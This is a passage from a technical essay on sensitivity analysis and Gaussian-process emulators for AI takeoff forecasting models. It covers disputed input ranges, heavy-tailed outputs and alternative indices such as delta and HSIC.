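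Le Gratiet and colleagues had better results for an input with a first-order index of zero, probably because pick-freeze estimates can be negative, which lets the interval include zero. But for another input, their 95% intervals contained the true index less than 95% of the time. They suspect the emulators approximated that input's effect poorly, and they conclude that the method works only if the Gaussian process's variance reflects its real errors. An emulator that fails the coverage test is therefore also likely to give intervals for the indices that are too narrow.

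Marrel and colleagues also analysed a simulation of radioactive strontium in groundwater at a waste site in Russia. Using 300 runs with 20 inputs, they built an emulator that kept three of the inputs. The sensitivity indices for these three, with 90% intervals, were 0.69 (0.56 to 0.83), 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) and 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11). Emulator error is very unlikely to change which input ranks first. The second and third intervals overlap slightly, and a better test than overlap is to count how many of the functions drawn from the emulator rank one input above the other. Based on the published standard deviations, and assuming independent errors, the second input would rank above the third in about 97% of them.

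A tree-based emulator of the same simulation had a Q² of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the Gaussian process. Its sensitivity indices for the three inputs were 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03, all outside the Gaussian process's intervals. Both emulators ranked the same input first, but their results would lead to different conclusions about whether the second was worth studying.

### Does the simulator match the world?

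Engineers usually use "validation" to mean comparing a simulator with reality, but Bastos and O'Hagan use it to mean comparing an emulator with its simulator. An emulator of a takeoff model can therefore be validated in their sense even if the model's forecasts are wrong.

The obvious way to test a forecasting model is to backtest it, starting it at a past date and comparing its output with what happened next. Kwa would have liked to do this with data from before 2026, but he concluded in his note for METR that it probably wasn't feasible, because the main effect in his model is the automation of AI research and there was very little of that before 2025.

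A version of Kwa's model with the wrong α could fit past data about as well as one with the right α. Kwa assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. With α at 0.2, this raises research output by only 6% to 15%, and the effect in earlier years would have been even smaller. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year in his model until 2029, and growth at anything close to that rate would make such a small effect hard to detect.

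Researchers can still test parts of the model. Kwa suggests randomised trials of how much faster people work with AI, repeated over time, and yearly counts of newly automated tasks. These would narrow the ranges of some inputs and might show that automation doesn't follow the S-shaped curve he assumes. They would not test the date the whole model produces.

### What should a published analysis report?

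Semenova compared 20 recent studies that used emulators and found little consistency in how they chose their runs or described their data. For a takeoff model, a reader would need at least the following to judge the results:

- the output and its scale, and the distribution of every input
- the number of training runs and test runs, how the analyst chose them, and how many runs failed
- Q² on the test runs, and the typical error in years or as a factor, both overall and for the fastest takeoffs
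- how many test runs fell inside their intervals, how many should have, and where the misses were
- an interval for each index, with emulator error and Monte Carlo error shown separately, and the share of variance that the emulator leaves unexplained
- how often each leading input outranks the next, and whether a second kind of emulator gives the same order
- any evidence that the simulator itself is right

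The runs of a takeoff simulator are small tables of numbers, so the analyst can publish all of them and let other people fit their own emulators.

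## What if nobody knows the range of an input?

Sensitivity indices depend on the distribution the analyst gives each input, and for many inputs to takeoff models there is little evidence to base it on. Suppose an output is the sum of three independent inputs with the same range, so each accounts for a third of the variance. Doubling the range of one input quadruples its variance and raises its share from one third to two thirds (four parts out of six), even though the simulator is unchanged.

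In a weighted sum, an input's share is proportional to (b · w)², where b is how strongly the output responds to the input and w is the width of the input's range. The simulator determines b, but the analyst chooses w, so an input may rank high only because it was given a wide range, as in a one-at-a-time test.

In the toy model, the growth rate g accounts for about 4% of the variance in log takeoff time if d ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and g ranges from 0.5 to 2. A forecaster who is sure that d is between −0.1 and 0.1 gets 50% for g from the same equation. This forecaster would tell a funder that d and g are about equally worth studying, while someone using the wider range for d would advise studying d and ignoring g.

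The range of one input can also change the index of another, so two people who agree about an input's range can still disagree about its importance. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, use the function 2 · X2 · e^(−2·X1) + X3² as an example. With X2 and X3 uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, X2 accounts for 79% of the variance if X1 is 0 and for 6% if X1 is 1.

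### Disputed ranges

Even an input with good data can have a disputed range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates how quickly the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time is growing. The answer depends on which models the trend includes:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
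| since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's confidence interval for the middle row is 107 to 161 days, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. The three rows together run from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year, a range twice as wide. If this growth rate were one of the three equal inputs above, using the wider range would raise its share from one third to two thirds.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the tasks used. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. People have been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more, and METR estimated the other times.

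The choice of starting year depends partly on whether one expects the recent acceleration to last. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Newer models haven't settled the question. In a chart by Poleg that runs to April 2026, the doubling time is still about 188 days over all years but about 129 days since 2023.

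The disagreement is wider for software efficiency, meaning how many times less compute it takes each year to train a model of the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They calculate it as

yearly gain = exp(Δb / k)

where Δb is the yearly rise in frontier models' capability scores that growing compute doesn't explain, and k is how much the score rises with the logarithm of compute. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a gain of about 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and about 20 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the range would be 1 to 10. So four models determine whether the input spans 1 order of magnitude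 or 1.7, which nearly triples its variance.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits trends through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. The median trend is a gain of 16 times a year, but an average using the author's subjective weights gives 60. The author's forecast for the next year is about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The paper contrasts its estimate with that of an often-cited 2024 paper, also led by Ho, which found about 3 times a year. The 2024 paper covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, whereas MIRI's estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. Some of the gap therefore comes from measuring different things, and a modeller has to decide which quantity belongs in the simulator's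 equation.

In the studies collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error bars on yearly software progress run from about 1.1 to 300 times. The author's best guess is 10 times, probably between 2 and 50, though that guess might be different on another day. The post also describes a more basic problem, that software progress may not be a single number. In one set of experiments, the transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains grow with compute like this, a wider range for the yearly gain won't help, and the simulator needs an equation that links software progress to compute instead.

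Other inputs have hardly any supporting data. AI Futures Project says only some of its model's inputs rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". In his note for METR, Kwa calls his ranges "basically educated guesses". He puts automation slowness between 1.5 and 4.2, but reports that his colleague David Rein would start the range at 2.1. With symmetric distributions, Rein's range has about 40% less variance. If slowness accounted for half the variance in the date under Kwa's range (an invented figure), it would account for about 38% under Rein's, assuming its effect is linear. Rein would expect a later date and consider slowness less important to study.

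### Outside the design

An emulator makes it easy to try a new range, but its predictions may be badly wrong if the range extends beyond the runs it was built from. For example, the toy model's three-run emulator was built from runs at d = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table gives its predictions in years for lower values of d, and those of the version with a straight-line mean, with two-standard-deviation ranges in brackets.

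| d | Toy model | Emulator, constant mean | Emulator, straight-line mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 79,000 | 3,100 (150 to 65,000) | 32,000 (8,000 to 130,000) |
| −1 | 1 million | 1,300 (9 to 175,000) | 120,000 (12,000 to 1.1 million) |
| −1.5 | 667 million | 91 (0.1 to 76,000) | 1.7 million (77,000 to 36 million) |

At d = −0.8, the constant-mean emulator's prediction is too low by a factor of 25, and the true value is just outside its range. The nearest run, at d = −0.5, has a correlation of 0.84 with the new point, so it still raises the prediction well above the mean. The prediction peaks at about 3,600 years near d = −0.7. Farther out, the correlations with all three runs fall towards zero, and the prediction returns to the mean of the logarithms, which corresponds to 38 years. A user who explored this region would conclude that takeoff gets shorter as ideas get harder to find, but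 in the toy model it gets longer.

The emulator's stated uncertainty doesn't grow enough to make up for this. Its variance can't exceed σ², which the analyst estimated from the runs inside the design. A straight-line mean helps at first because it continues the downward trend, but the toy model's curve steepens to about twice the slope of the line. By d = −1.5, the emulator with the straight-line mean is wrong by a factor of 400.

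The predictive variance can still serve as a warning. It is 1.8% of σ² at d = 0.25, which is inside the design, and 20% at d = −0.8. An interactive tool could hide a prediction if this fraction exceeds some limit. That would be safer than checking each input against its range, because a combination of 33 inputs can be within every range and still be far from any run.

### The cost of a wider design

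The obvious remedy is to run the simulator over wider ranges than any forecaster considers plausible. For software efficiency, the design could cover growth of 1.1 to 300 times a year on a log scale. This range determines where the emulator has runs to learn from, not how likely each value is. Each forecaster can then apply their own probability distribution within it.

Spreading the same number of runs over a wider range makes predictions in the middle less reliable. If the toy emulator's three runs are at d = −1, 0 and 1 instead, with the same length scale, its prediction at d = 0.25 is 3.5 years. That is close to the true 3.9, but the uncertainty range is 0.02 to 550 years, compared with 1.0 to 6.1 years for the narrower design. Keeping the old spacing would take five runs instead of three.

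Widening input ranges makes emulation harder more quickly when there are many inputs. Doubling an input's range halves its length scale relative to that range, which quadruples its contribution to the total sensitivity that Loeppky and colleagues use to judge how hard a simulator is to emulate. Ten runs per input usually suffice when the total is 10, but doubling every range raises it to 40, where extra runs may barely help.

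It is therefore better to widen only the disputed ranges. Doubling the range of an input with a weak effect adds little to total sensitivity. If the input's length scale is twice its original range, its contribution rises from 0.125 to 0.5. If the length scale is half the original range, the contribution rises from 2 to 8. Unfortunately, forecasters often argue most about inputs with strong effects.

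### One emulator, many distributions

If the design is wide enough, the analyst can calculate indices for any number of forecasters without running the simulator again. One way is to reweight the existing runs. Each run gets the weight

weight = new density / old density

where the densities are the probabilities that the forecaster and the original sample assign to that run's inputs, per unit of input space. Runs that the forecaster considers likely then count for more, and those outside the forecaster's ranges don't count at all.

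Reweighting wastes most of the runs when there are many inputs. If a forecaster's ranges for 33 inputs are each 10% narrower than the sampled ones, about 3% of the runs, or 310 out of 10,000, fall inside all of them. The analyst can instead draw a new sample from the forecaster's distribution and use an emulator to predict the output for each draw.

The analyst must also decide whether to pool the forecasters. Suppose one forecaster expects a fast takeoff and another expects a slow one, and both think g is between 0.5 and 2. The toy model gives these shares of the variance in log takeoff time:

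| Forecaster | Range of d | Share for d | Share for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 to 0.5 | 11% | 89% |
| Slow | −0.5 to −0.3 | 73% | 27% |
| Both, equally weighted | both ranges | 98% | 2% |

The fast forecaster sees little reason to study d, because takeoff lasts a few years anywhere in that range. But the two forecasters disagree almost entirely about d, so d dominates the pooled result. A funder who wants to settle the dispute should use the pooled row. The separate rows show what each forecaster would learn from research if that forecaster is right.

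When nobody has written down a set of distributions, the analyst can generate one. In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) did this for a model of rice growth. They generated many input distributions, imitating the differences that would arise if modellers had drawn on different publications, and ran a Sobol analysis for each. The two most important inputs changed places in 22% of cases. The results depended most on the distributions of inputs with nonlinear effects or interactions, and takeoff simulators have many such inputs.

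Hart and Gremaud search for the worst case instead. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, start from a finished analysis and proceed as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes that each contain at least 50 runs.
2. For each box, calculate whether making its inputs slightly more probable would raise or lower the index.
3. Raise the probability of every box that pushes the index up and lower the others, or the reverse, and recalculate all the indices by reweighting the runs.
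4. Make the change as large as possible without increasing the relative sampling error by more than half.

Even modest changes to the inputs' distributions can shift a sensitivity index when every range stays the same. Suppose a model adds three equal inputs. If the outer half of the first input's range becomes a third more probable and the inner half a third less, while the opposite happens to the other two, the first input's index rises from 0.33 to 0.45. Making the opposite changes to all three instead lowers it from 0.33 to 0.23.

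In their other paper, Hart and Gremaud vary each input's distribution separately. They applied this method to a model of a spreading pollutant with nine inputs, each within 30% of a central value. Source strength ranked first under the original distributions but fell to fifth in the worst case. Three other inputs stayed unimportant whatever the change. An analyst could safely drop those three, but shouldn't tell a funder that source strength is definitely the most important input.

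The method can't extend an input's range, because there are no runs outside it to reweight. It is also limited to distributions near the original, and it can make the indices look more robust than they are. When Hart and Gremaud gave one input of a weather-like system a lopsided distribution, the indices at first appeared robust because the boxes had not divided that input's range. A better set of boxes revealed larger changes. Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with a wide range that has more probability near the best guess, or letting the ends of the range vary too. With an emulator, either option takes little computation as long as the design covers the whole range.

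A range of indices still doesn't show how much research would help. An index measures the effect of learning an input's exact value. *Distributional sensitivity analysis* (2015) calls the assumption that research could do this optimistic when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose one input has an index of 0.5, but a study could narrow its range by only 10%. In an additive model, that would remove about a tenth of the output variance. Learning the exact value of an input with an index of 0.2 would remove twice as much.

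### Asking experts

Structured elicitation is meant to replace one modeller's guess with a distribution that several experts can defend. In Oakley and O'Hagan's Sheffield method, each expert privately gives a median and a range for the quantity. A facilitator shows everyone the answers, the experts explain their differences, and the group then agrees on what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe. In Roger Cooke's method, the analyst combines the experts' answers without a group discussion. The analyst also asks them about quantities whose true values the analyst already knows, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should.

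Experts often find it easier to judge something they can picture than an exponent in an equation. In the toy model, each doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before, so the facilitator could ask about that ratio. An expert who answers "between 10% shorter and 10% longer" implies that d is between −0.14 and 0.15. If g is 1, takeoff then lasts between 5.8 and 41 years. Showing experts this range before they commit to an answer lets them notice if they don't believe it.

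The wording of a question can affect the answers as much as the choice of experts does. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether researchers had to give the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. A facilitator should ask the question both ways and have the experts reconcile their answers.

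Elicitation takes a lot of expert time, so it makes sense to screen the inputs first and elicit only those that could change the ranking. An analyst using Cooke's method can score experts on next year's benchmark results, but nobody knows whether people who predict those well are any better at judging the returns to research done entirely by AI.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy problems, looks for the combinations of inputs that produce a particular outcome. The analyst runs the simulator or emulator thousands of times over wide input ranges and marks the runs that produce that outcome, such as a takeoff of less than three years. An algorithm then searches for a simple region that contains most of the marked runs and few others. One common algorithm, the patient rule induction method, starts with a box around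 all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from whichever side most increases the share of marked runs in the box.

The analyst judges a box by its coverage, the share of all marked runs that it contains, and its density, the share of runs in it that are marked. In the toy model, with d spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and g evenly on a log scale between 0.5 and 2, about 16% of runs reach a millionfold improvement in less than three years. Two boxes describe them:

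| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| d above 0.25 and g above 1 | 73% | 94% |
| d above 0.15 and g above 0.7 | almost 100% | 61% |

A fast takeoff is nearly certain when the inputs fall inside the smaller box, and it almost never happens when they fall outside the larger one. Researchers can look for evidence about these conditions without agreeing on how probable they are.

Coverage and density still depend on the distribution from which the analyst sampled the inputs, but the boundary between fast and slow takeoffs doesn't. If g can't exceed 2, a takeoff of less than three years requires d to be above 0.14, whatever the distribution of d. The boundary is curved because faster growth today can make up for weaker feedback, so a box can only approximate it.

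An emulator can supply the thousands of runs, but its errors matter most near the boundary, where even a small error can put a run on the wrong side. The analyst should therefore reserve some simulator runs for inputs where the emulator predicts a value close to three years.

### Should anyone assign probabilities?

Decision analysts call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how probable different values of its inputs are. Some think analysts should not assign probabilities then, and others think assigning them is unavoidable.

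Those who assign probabilities argue that a decision implies them anyway. A funder who backs a safety project that needs ten years is in effect betting against a three-year takeoff, and stating the probability lets other people criticise that bet. AI Futures Project defends its model similarly, as a way to weigh considerations openly instead of in one's head. Probabilities also give unlikely results less weight. If the design extends to d = −1.5, the results include a takeoff of 667 million years, which without probabilities counts as much as a takeoff of 14 years.

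The main objection to using a probability distribution is that it implies knowledge nobody has, and that there's no neutral way to express ignorance. Suppose an analyst knows only that METR's growth rate is somewhere between the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, and treats every value as equally likely. The midpoint is growth of 5.9 times a year if those values are doubling times, 7.9 times if they are doublings per year, and 10.5 times if they are yearly growth factors. Each choice also gives different sensitivity indices.

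The modellers don't fully trust their own distributions either. Davidson adjusted his Monte Carlo results by eye to allow for what the simulator leaves out, lowering the 10th percentile of takeoff time from 0.8 years to 0.3 and raising the 90th from 12.5 to 20. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project moved the 90th percentile of his timeline from 2062 to 2085, partly because of unknown mistakes in the model. These adjustments may well be sensible, but they were made outside the models, so sensitivity indices can't measure how much of the final uncertainty comes from them.

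A compromise is to use a set of distributions and report the range of indices, but this works only if the set is limited. In the sum of three equal inputs, if each range could be from half to twice its stated width, any one input's share could be anywhere from 3% to 89%. To get a useful ranking, the analyst has to rule out some of those widths, which takes evidence or expert judgment. For an input with neither, it's more honest to report the value at which the outcome changes, such as d = 0.14 for a three-year takeoff, than to give it a rank.

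## What do heavy tails do to the emulator and to the indices?

A distribution has a heavy tail when its extreme values are common enough to dominate the mean or the variance. Takeoff times tend to have heavy tails because simulators compute them by multiplying and dividing uncertain numbers. Sobol indices are shares of the variance, so if a few very long takeoffs account for most of the variance, those runs determine which inputs look important.

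### How heavy is the tail?

Davidson published percentiles for the time from 20% to 100% automation in the Full Takeoff Model, counting only runs that reach full automation by 2100. They are close to the percentiles of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed. The right-hand column of the table comes from a lognormal with the same median and a log standard deviation of 1.

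| | Full Takeoff Model (years) | Lognormal (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| 99th | 28 | 29.7 |
| Mean | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In this lognormal, the slowest 1% of takeoffs account for about half of the variance. The true tail may be heavier than the published one, because a takeoff that starts in 2060 is counted only if it lasts no more than 40 years.

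### When the variance is infinite

The toy model can produce a much heavier tail. Suppose there is no finite milestone and takeoff ends only when software becomes infinitely good. For positive d, that happens at

T = 1 / (d · g)

With g = 1, T is longer than t years exactly when d is below 1/t. If d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, then

P(T > t) = 2/t, for t of 2 or more

One takeoff in ten lasts more than 20 years, one in a hundred more than 200, and one in a thousand more than 2,000. Takeoffs of 20 to 200 years add 4.6 years to the mean, as do those of 200 to 2,000 years and each tenfold range after that, so the mean is infinite. The variance is also infinite, so Sobol indices, which divide by it, are undefined.

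Software will still print indices. In a sample of 10,000 runs, the longest takeoff is typically around 29,000 years, and that run usually accounts for more than half of the sample's variance. A second sample would have a different longest run and could give quite different indices.

The 1/t tail appears whenever d has a positive probability density just above zero, whatever the rest of its distribution. If the density falls to zero in proportion to d, the tail falls as 1/t², so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. If d can't be below 0.1, no takeoff lasts more than ten years, so the variance is finite. Whether the indices exist therefore depends on how plausible one finds values of d barely above zero, and nobody has good evidence about that.

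Real simulators have finite milestones, which cut the tail off. For a millionfold improvement with g = 1, T can't exceed 13.8 years unless d is negative. With d anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, the mean is 178 years and the median 13.8. The variance is finite, but the longest takeoffs still dominate it. (With no finite milestone and a negative d, takeoff never ends, a case for the next section.)

An analyst can also impose a cut-off, but then the answer depends on where it is. In the 1/t example, counting every takeoff longer than 100 years as exactly 100 makes the variance finite. Moving the cut-off to 1,000 years makes the variance about 13 times as large.

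### Three multiplied inputs

Heavy tails distort the indices even when the variance is finite. Suppose takeoff time is the product of three independent lognormal inputs, A, B and C, whose logarithms have variances of 2.25, 1 and 0.25. (These are invented values.) Write si for the log variance of input i and s for the total, 3.5. On the log scale the product is a sum, so each input's share is just si/s. On the raw scale, in years, the indices are

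first-order index: Si = (e^si − 1) / (e^s − 1)

total index: Ti = (e^s − e^(s − si)) / (e^s − 1)

Both formulas follow from the variance of a lognormal quantity with mean 1 and log variance s, which is e^s − 1.

| Input | Log variance | Share on log scale | First-order index, years | Total index, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

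The simulator only multiplies three numbers, but when its output is measured in years, the first-order indices add up to 0.33, so interactions account for two thirds of the variance. A share that large would normally suggest a more complicated simulator.

Interactions are larger when the tail is heavier. If the log variances are scaled down proportionally until they total 1, about the value for the Full Takeoff Model, the shares on the log scale stay the same, but the first-order indices in years rise to 0.52, 0.19 and 0.04, which add up to 0.76. Giving every input a wider range would therefore increase the interactions without changing the equation.

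Estimating these indices from a sample is harder still. With n runs, the typical relative error in the estimated variance is about

√((κ − 1) / n)

where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values matter. For a normal distribution κ is 3. For a lognormal, with w = e^s,

κ = w⁴ + 2w³ + 3w² − 3

With 10,000 runs, the error in the estimated variance is 1.4% for a normal output and 11% for a lognormal one with a log variance of 1. With a log variance of 3.5, the error is about 1,100%, which makes the estimate useless, and reducing it to 10% would take 128 million runs. In this case, about half of the variance comes from the longest 0.01% of takeoffs, and a sample of 10,000 contains only one of these on average. Most samples therefore badly underestimate the variance, and a few greatly overestimate it.

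Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, shows the effect of heavy tails with the output exp(X1 + 2·X2), where both inputs are standard normal. The exact first-order indices are 0.01 for X1 and 0.36 for X2, and the total indices are 0.64 and 0.99. His estimates did not converge when he used the raw output, but they converged quickly once he took logarithms.

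### The emulator's problems

A Gaussian process uses a single variance for every output, so if one run lasts 2,000 years and most last less than 20, that run sets the variance for all the others. This is why the three-run emulator predicted negative takeoff times when the analyst fitted it to raw years.

Fitting the emulator to logarithms fixes this, but converting the predictions back to years needs care. If the prediction on the log scale has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, then in years

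median: exp(m)

mean: exp(m + s²/2)

For the three-run emulator at d = 0.25, the median prediction is 2.5 years and the mean is 2.7. At d = −1, well outside the design, the median is about 1,300 years and the mean about 26,000. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from the emulator's uncertainty, so an analyst who calculated indices from such means would be measuring that uncertainty. If the analyst also allows for uncertainty about σ², the prediction on the log scale follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and the mean in years becomes infinite. Medians and percentiles are safer to report.

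Logarithms may not be quite the right transformation. In the Full Takeoff Model, the time to automate the last 80% of software and hardware research has a median of 4.3 years. The 90th percentile is 3.4 times the median, but the median is only 2.7 times the 10th percentile, so the logarithms are still slightly skewed. A warped Gaussian process fits the transformation along with the length scales. The analyst chooses a flexible family of increasing functions, and the fitting program picks the one that makes the transformed outputs look most like a Gaussian process. This adds several parameters to fit, which is risky when there are few runs.

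A Student-t process replaces the multivariate normal distribution of a Gaussian process with a heavier-tailed one. With the same length scales, it gives the same point predictions as a Gaussian process, but its uncertainty grows when the runs vary more than expected. It is less useful here than its name suggests, because its distribution is still symmetric and so can give negative takeoff times, and because with many runs it is almost the same as a Gaussian process with σ² estimated from the data.

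An emulator can supply 128 million predictions, enough to make the sampling error negligible. But in the example with a log variance of 3.5, half of the variance comes from a region so rare that the design may not contain any runs there. The analyst would then have precise estimates of the emulator's indices, which may differ from the model's.

### Five answers for the same inputs

Analysts can handle a heavy tail by changing the scale of the output or by measuring something other than variance. The table gives illustrative results for A, B and C, with a total log variance of 1 and a median takeoff of 2.9 years.

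| Measure | A | B | C | Which input would tell us most about... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index, years | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 | the number of years? |
| First-order index, log scale | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | takeoff time as a factor? |
| First-order index, ranks | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.07 | the place of a run between fastest and slowest? |
| Delta index | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.09 | the whole distribution? |
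| First-order index, under one year or not | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.03 | whether takeoff lasts less than a year? |

The order is the same in every row because all three inputs affect takeoff in the same way. The order can change when inputs matter in different parts of the range.

To use ranks, the analyst sorts the runs by takeoff time and replaces each time with its position in the list. The longest takeoff then has rank 10,000 whether it lasts 30 years or 30,000, so the variance is always finite. Taking logarithms also gives a finite variance for the 1/t tail. If d is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 and g is spread evenly on a log scale from 0.5 to 2, the logarithm of T has a variance of 1.16. d accounts for 86% of that variance and g for 14%.

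Sensitivity results on a transformed scale do not apply to the output in years. In Plischke's example, the shares on the log scale are 0.2 and 0.8, but the first input has a total index of 0.64 in years, which cannot be calculated from those two shares alone. The formulas above convert indices between the two scales if the output is a product of lognormal inputs, but there is no general formula for a real simulator.

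### Does a log scale hide the dangerous cases?

On a log scale, the difference between 10 and 100 years counts the same as that between 1 and 10. If the largest outputs are the dangerous ones, a log scale gives less weight to the outputs a risk analyst wants to know about.

The objection is serious for nuclear waste, where the output is a radiation dose. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, points out that a factor of two near the legal dose limit can matter much more than a factor of a thousand at a harmless level. A log scale gives the factor of a thousand far more weight, and it can't handle doses of zero. But the raw scale also did badly, because the 25 highest doses in 3,000 runs of a model of a German waste repository accounted for half of the variance.

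Becker's answer is to choose a scale that reflects harm. One of his transformations is

log₂(1 + y/a)

where a is a threshold below which the output matters little. Small outputs stay near zero, the threshold becomes 1, and large outputs grow slowly. After transformations of this kind, it took the top 4% to 5% of runs to supply half of the variance. The most important input, the volume of a pocket of brine in the salt, had a first-order index below 0.04 during one period on the raw scale. On the transformed scales it was between 0.32 and 0.44 in the same period.

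In a second repository model, the transformations changed which input ranked first for most of the simulated period. But except at early times, the indices still differed between Becker's three separate random samples about as much as they did without the transformations.

For takeoff duration, the objection mostly favors the log scale. If the fear is that governments and companies will have no time to react, the dangerous takeoffs are the short ones, and a log scale gives those more weight than raw years do. On a log scale, going from 0.3 to 0.8 years counts as much as going from 10 to 27. This can give very short takeoffs too much weight, since the difference between one day and ten days also counts as much as the difference between one year and ten years. With Becker's formula and a threshold of one year, the second difference counts about 70 times as much as the first.

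The original objection does apply to other outputs of a risk model, such as deaths or economic damage. For those, the analyst should use a scale that represents how bad each outcome is, or study the extreme outcomes separately.

### Measures that don't depend on the scale

Emanuele Borgonovo, who proposed the delta index, defined it as

δi = ½ · E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xi)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the output and f(y | Xi) is its density when input i is known. The integral is the area between the two curves, and E averages over the input's possible values. The index is 0 if the input has no effect and 1 if the input determines the output completely.

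Taking logarithms stretches both curves in the same way and leaves the area between them unchanged. The index also exists when the variance is infinite. It is 0.39 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.09 for C on either scale, whether the total log variance is 1 or 3.5.

Delta doesn't depend on the scale of the output, but Plischke found that a standard method of estimating densities failed on the raw output of his example. The solution is to estimate delta on the log scale, because the result also holds in years. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, recommend combining a transformation with an index that it leaves unchanged. They found that transformations can make estimates converge when they otherwise would not, but warn that the results may mislead if the index changes with the scale, as Sobol' indices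 do.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (Da Veiga, 2013) shows that delta belongs to a large family of indices that compare densities, all of which have this invariance. Another member is mutual information, which measures how many bits an input reveals about the output. According to *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015), indices in this family also work when inputs depend on each other, as they do in takeoff models. Their main drawback is that they don't divide a total into shares. The three deltas above add up to 0.68, but the remaining 0.32 does not measure interactions.

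Da Veiga also proposed using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which avoids estimating densities. It measures whether pairs of runs with similar values of an input also tend to have similar outputs. Let k be the similarity of two input values and l the similarity of two outputs, each of them 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. For two independent runs, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′),

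HSIC = E[k(X, X′) · l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] · E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 · E[ E[k(X, X′) | X] · E[l(Y, Y′) | Y] ]

With suitable similarity functions, HSIC(X, Y) is zero only when the input and the output are independent. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) divides it by √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)) to get an index between 0 and 1. Since no similarity exceeds 1, a single takeoff of 29,000 years can't dominate the result. Distance correlation, a related measure, uses distances instead of similarities, so it needs a finite mean and fails for the 1/t tail.

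HSIC changes if the analyst takes logarithms of the output, because that changes which outputs count as similar. Its standard form also doesn't split into main effects and interactions. In *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) note that adding an input to a group can lower the group's HSIC, even though the larger group contains at least as much information about the output. They propose first-order and total HSIC indices that are easier to interpret and allow correlated inputs.

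For takeoff models, HSIC is probably most useful for screening. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) recommends using dependence measures such as HSIC with statistical tests of independence when there are few runs or many inputs. An analyst could use them to discard most of a model's 33 inputs before building an emulator.

### Fast and slow takeoffs can depend on different inputs

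A first-order Sobol index measures how much knowing an input would improve a forecast of the mean, with squared error as the penalty. Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2013), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, replace squared error with other penalties to suit other purposes. For the 90th percentile, they penalise underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, because the 90th percentile is the forecast that minimises the expected penalty. The index is the share of the expected penalty that knowing the input removes.

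Their example has two independent inputs with the same exponential distribution, one added to the output and the other subtracted from it. Think of the output as the logarithm of takeoff time, with one input that can only lengthen takeoff and another that can only shorten it. Sobol's index is 0.5 for both. Maume-Deschamps and Niang (2017), in *Estimation of quantile oriented sensitivity indices*, give these values for the quantile index:

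| Percentile | Input that lengthens takeoff | Input that shortens takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 50th | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 99th | 0.80 | 0.06 |

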